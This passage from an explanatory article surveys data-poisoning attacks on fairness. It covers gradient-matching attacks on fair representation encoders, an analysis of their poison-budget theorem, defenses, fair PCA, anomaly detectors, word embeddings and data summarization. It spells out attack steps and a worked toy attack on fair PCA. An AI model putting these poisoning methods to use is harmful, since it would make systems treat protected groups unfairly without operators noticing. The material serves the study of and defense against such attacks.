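1. The attacker trains a copy of the encoder normally.
2. They compute the direction in which the encoder's parameters would have to move to raise s on a set of target people.
3. They compute the direction in which training on the altered records would move the parameters.
4. They adjust the features of those records, step by step, to bring the two directions as close together as possible, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

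An operator who trains on these records unknowingly raises the score. Each altered feature must stay within its range in the clean data. The attacker's objective also includes a penalty of λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂‖δ‖₂² on the changes δ to each record. The first term sets many small changes to zero, and the second discourages large ones.

### How many records the attacker needs

Theorem 3.4 gives a share of altered records that is enough to raise the score:

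P/N ≥ c + αCσ² / (2n‖∇U‖²) + αC/2.

P is the number of altered records and N the size of the training set. The learning rate is α, and n is the batch size, the number of records in each training step. The constant C limits how quickly the gradients can change, σ is the size of the random noise in one record's gradient, and ∇U is the gradient of the attacker's objective, −s. The c in this formula is another small constant, such as 0.0001.

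If αC is 0.01 and the noise ratio σ²/‖∇U‖² equals the batch size, the two fractions are 0.005 each and the bound is 1.01 percent.

Liu and colleagues present this as the minimum number of poisoned records, but their proof shows only that this share is enough for each training step to raise the score on average. A smaller share may also be enough. One step of the proof bounds the size of the poisoned part of a batch by the size of the whole batch. Using the expected size of the poisoned part instead removes nearly all of the last term, and about 0.5 percent is then enough in the same example.

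The theorem also applies to only one step at a time. As the score approaches its maximum, the gradient ∇U shrinks and the required share of records grows. By the published formula, an attacker with 5 percent of the records in this example is sure of progress only until the gradient has shrunk to a third of its original length. The theorem does not show how unfair the vectors will be by then.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The first, that the gradients change smoothly, is standard. The second is that the clean records push a well-trained model in random directions that cancel out. This is reasonable when the attack begins, but once the altered records have moved the parameters, the clean ones will tend to pull the parameters back. The third and most demanding is that an altered record's gradient equals the attacker's gradient on average, in both length and direction, whereas gradient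 matching aligns only the direction. If the altered records' gradients point the right way but are a tenth as long, the 0.5 percent becomes about 5 percent.

### Tests on four models

The main tests used the Adult census data (48,842 records), with protected groups defined by sex, and the German credit data (1,000 records), with protected groups defined by two age bands. Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset as the target people and altered 5 to 15 percent of the remaining records, chosen at random. Five percent is about 1,950 records on Adult and 40 on German. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each target person's group from their vector and treated a drop in its loss as an increase in leakage.

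The attack increased the leak in all four models, even when only 5 percent of the training data was poisoned. Liu and colleagues show the size of the increase only in charts. They compared the attack with four versions of an older one, which copies existing records and flips either the class label or the recorded group. Against CFAIR on the German data, only one of the four versions worked at each of the three budgets. Some versions worked at 10 percent but failed at 15. Versions that flipped the group occasionally did better than the new attack, so false group records can harm fair representations as well as fair clusters. The new attack also worked on two other datasets and, against the two ICVAE models, when the protected attribute was race, with three categories.

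The classifiers that later used the vectors became less fair in most settings, but their accuracy changed little, so an operator who checks only accuracy would probably miss the attack. Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the harm to classifiers. If I(g(z), y), the information a classifier's predictions carry about the label y, exceeds H(y | a), the uncertainty left in y once the group is known, the predictions must also carry information about the group. This condition is rarely met, so the experiments are much better evidence. For example, if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large one have good credit, a classifier would need to capture 97 percent of the information in the label.

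The changes were less sparse than one might expect from the penalty. With λ₁ = 0.0025, the penalty cut their total size by a third without weakening the attack on CFAIR. With λ₁ = 0.01, the total fell by about half and the attack still worked reasonably well. Even then, the attack on the ICVAE models altered more than 70 percent of Adult's 112 features. Many of those features are probably columns of zeros and ones that stand for categories such as occupation. Keeping each value within the clean range would still allow fractions in these columns, such as 0.3 for salesperson, which a simple check would catch. Liu and colleagues alter the data after this kind of preprocessing and argue that a malicious data provider could release a poisoned dataset in that form.

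Other choices in the tests favor the attacker. The operator continued training the same model that the attacker had used to craft the records, for 20 more passes over Adult or 50 over German. Training always used the same random seed and kept the records in the same order in every pass. The five repetitions varied only which records the attacker altered, so they don't show whether the attack would work on a model trained from a different random start. The tests also measured the leak on the same target people that the attacker had used to craft the alterations. The result probably holds for other people on Adult, which had nearly 10,000 target people, but this is less certain on German, which had only 200.

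The measure also has a weakness, because the logistic regression's loss can fall without the information rising. In the example with blue people at −1 and +1, a logistic regression can't find the groups, although the vector already reveals them. If training moved all the blue people to +1, the loss would drop sharply but the information would stay the same.

### Smaller batches as a defense

By the theorem, smaller batches should make the attack harder, because the noise from clean records averages out less. Liu and colleagues varied the batch size between 256 and 1,024 on Adult, and smaller batches weakened the attack, as measured by s, on three of the four models. In the worked case, halving the batch raises the required share only from about 1 to 1.5 percent, so the theorem alone gives little reason to expect much protection against an attacker with 5 percent. Raising the learning rate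 should also make the attack harder, but it can make training diverge. Another option is to add noise to the gradients, which worked against the original gradient-matching attack on images.

No later attack on fair representations seems to have appeared. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) poisons the unlabeled images an encoder learns from, but it aims to make later classifiers mislabel particular images, regardless of group. Recent work on fairness poisoning has mostly targeted classifiers. In *Fairis* (2026), three parties jointly train shared layers of a network, and one of them tries to make the result unfair. The defense gives less weight to unusually unfair parties. On German credit data, this reduced the honest parties' fairness gap only from 0.390 to 0.364. On Adult it didn't help the honest parties, because they were already so unfair that the attacker didn't stand out.

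### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) also compresses records, but without a neural network. It projects them onto the d directions that preserve the most variation. A record's reconstruction error is its squared distance from its projection. PCA minimizes the total error, which can fall mostly on one group. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) reports that Samadi and colleagues found much higher average errors for one population than for another, for example when comparing education levels, even when the two populations were about the same size.

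In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi and colleagues define a group's loss as its error minus the smallest error that any d directions could give that group. They subtract this minimum because some groups are hard to compress whichever directions one picks, and equalizing the raw errors would only increase the other groups' errors. Fair PCA minimizes the larger of the groups' average losses. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of loss as a penalty, adding a multiple of the worst group's loss to the total error.

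The known attacks on PCA target quality rather than fairness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) finds the change to the data that rotates PCA's chosen directions as far as possible. A survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes attacks by Rubinstein and colleagues that ruin a PCA-based detector with a small amount of poisoned data. Nobody seems to have published an attack on fair PCA.

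A small example suggests that an attack on fair PCA would be easy. The data contains 100 red people, half one unit to the left of the origin and half one unit to the right, and 100 blue people, half one unit above it and half one unit below. Fair PCA with d = 1 picks a diagonal, which gives each group an average loss of 0.5. An attacker with a poison budget of 1 percent then adds two people recorded as blue, one 7.1 units to the left and one 7.1 units to the right. Their squared distances add up to 101, more than the 100 units of vertical variation among the real blue people, so the horizontal direction becomes the best one for the recorded blue group too. Fair PCA picks it and reports a loss of 0 for both groups, but the real blue people have an average loss of 1. An outlier check would find the two added points, but 26 people at a distance of 2 would have the same effect.

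*Distributionally Robust Fair Principal Components via Geodesic Descents* (2022) comes closest to a defense. It protects against every distribution within a set distance of each group's data. Of 15 datasets, it had the smallest gap between the groups' errors on 11 and the lowest total error on 9. But in those tests, the protected distance was inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks as groups grow, but not an attacker who controls a fixed share of the records.

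### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors, also called outlier detectors, flag unusual records, for example in fraud detection and policing. A fair detector flags the same share of every group, or makes errors at similar rates across groups. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) described research on fair detection as still at an early stage, and separately reviewed attacks that try to evade detection or corrupt the detector. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) still described fairness as largely unexplored for detectors that work on networks. No attack designed to make a detector unfair seems to exist yet.

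The closest evidence comes from a stress test by Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers, then damaged one group's data in four ways and ran four detectors. One detector, FairOD, adds fairness terms to its training objective.

In one kind of damage, which resembles a record attack, Ding and colleagues listed 5 to 40 percent of the disadvantaged group, or 2.5 to 20 percent of everyone, as members of the other group. Three of the detectors don't use group records and would be unaffected by false ones alone, so they also redrew some of these people's group-related features to resemble the other group's, as someone hiding their origin might change their stated birthplace.

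This broke the disadvantaged group into many small clusters. Local Outlier Factor, which compares each point with its neighbors, flagged more and more people in that group, and beyond some level it flagged nobody from the other group. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, was only slightly unfair. FairOD flagged more similar shares of the two groups, but it still wrongly flagged more people in the disadvantaged group. It had resisted the random removal of up to 80 percent of one group.

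Ding and colleagues chose the affected people at random, so these results correspond to the random baseline for the record attack on clustering. An attacker who chose the people and their new features could presumably do more harm by altering the same number of people. The tests also used only simulated data, in which noisy measurements of one group did little harm when the outliers were clustered and considerable harm when they were scattered.

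### Word embeddings

Word embeddings are vectors for words. Algorithms learn them from large bodies of text by tracking which words occur near each other, and the vectors pick up stereotypes in the process. The Word Embedding Association Test measures these stereotypes using two sets of target words, such as science and art words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. For each target word, it subtracts the average cosine similarity to the female words from the average similarity to the male words. The bias score is the average of these differences for science words minus the average for art words, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words. A positive score means that science words are more closely associated with male words, relative to female words, than art words are.

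Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced this score back to individual documents. Removing each document and retraining would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each removal with influence functions, which approximate how a model's best parameters shift when a little of the data changes. For GloVe, a common embedding algorithm, they held everything fixed except the word vectors. Each word's vector can then be updated separately, and only the words in the test affect the score. They tested the estimates on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and found them very accurate.

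Removing less than 1 percent of the *New York Times* articles was enough to reverse the measured bias. Brunet and colleagues built the method to explain bias and help reduce it, but they note that someone could use it to manipulate an embedding by selectively pruning the text. Their estimate is linear for small changes, so if removing a document lowers the bias, adding a second copy should raise it by a similar amount. An attacker could therefore use the same ranking to choose what to plant, but would need the text, or a good substitute for it, to compute the ranking.

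### Data summarization

A data summary is a small selection of items that stands in for the whole dataset. Lian, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy AI*, attack the similarity scores that an algorithm uses to choose the summary. In their main artificial benchmark, each dataset has 50 items in five clusters, the algorithm picks five items, and one set of changes has to damage ten such datasets at once. The attack reduced both the average share of clusters represented in the summaries and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the summary from 100 to 82 percent. A robust version of the summarization algorithm restored both to 100 percent.

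To do this, the attacker had to be allowed to make large changes to the similarities. These run from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each one by up to 0.5, which is about the usual similarity between two members of the same cluster. On real photographs, under other limits on the changes, the attack lowered the quality of the summary by less than 0.2 percent.

Lian and colleagues study quality and use no protected groups. But if the clusters were demographic groups, losing a cluster would leave a group out of the summary. Fair k-center methods that limit how many centers each group supplies aim to prevent much the same failure, so this attack would need little change to target fairness.

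### Comparison with the attacks on clustering

| Attack | Fairness score | What the attacker changes | Poison budget in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points, Chhabra and colleagues | Balance of the original points | Adds copies of existing points | 0.22 to 6 percent |
| Group records, Chhabra and colleagues | Balance of the points with untouched records | Group records of existing points | Mainly 3.75 and 15 percent |
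| Fair representations, Liu and colleagues | Fisher score, then the loss of a classifier that guesses the group | Other features of existing records | Mainly 5 to 15 percent |

The Fisher score is much less sensitive than balance to harm that falls on a few people. In an earlier example, ten blue people left a small cluster and the balance of 1,000 people fell from 1 to 0. Now suppose an encoder assigns one number to each of 500 red and 500 blue people, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in each group, and an attack moves ten red people to the value 10. That value now identifies them as red, but the Fisher score rises only from 0 to 0.01. An attack that maximizes this score therefore has to shift a whole group, so the reported damage is probably more widespread than a collapse in balance, which can come from a single cluster.

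The two attacks have budgets of similar size but need different kinds of access. The record attack needs only the clusters returned by each query, whereas Liu and colleagues need the encoder's gradients. But their attack leaves every group record true, so a limit on the number of wrong records, as in the method of Duppala and colleagues, would not protect against it.

A poisoned clustering affects the people in the dataset, while a poisoned encoder can also affect people who were never in the training data. A bank, for example, may keep using a poisoned encoder on new customers until it retrains the encoder on clean records.
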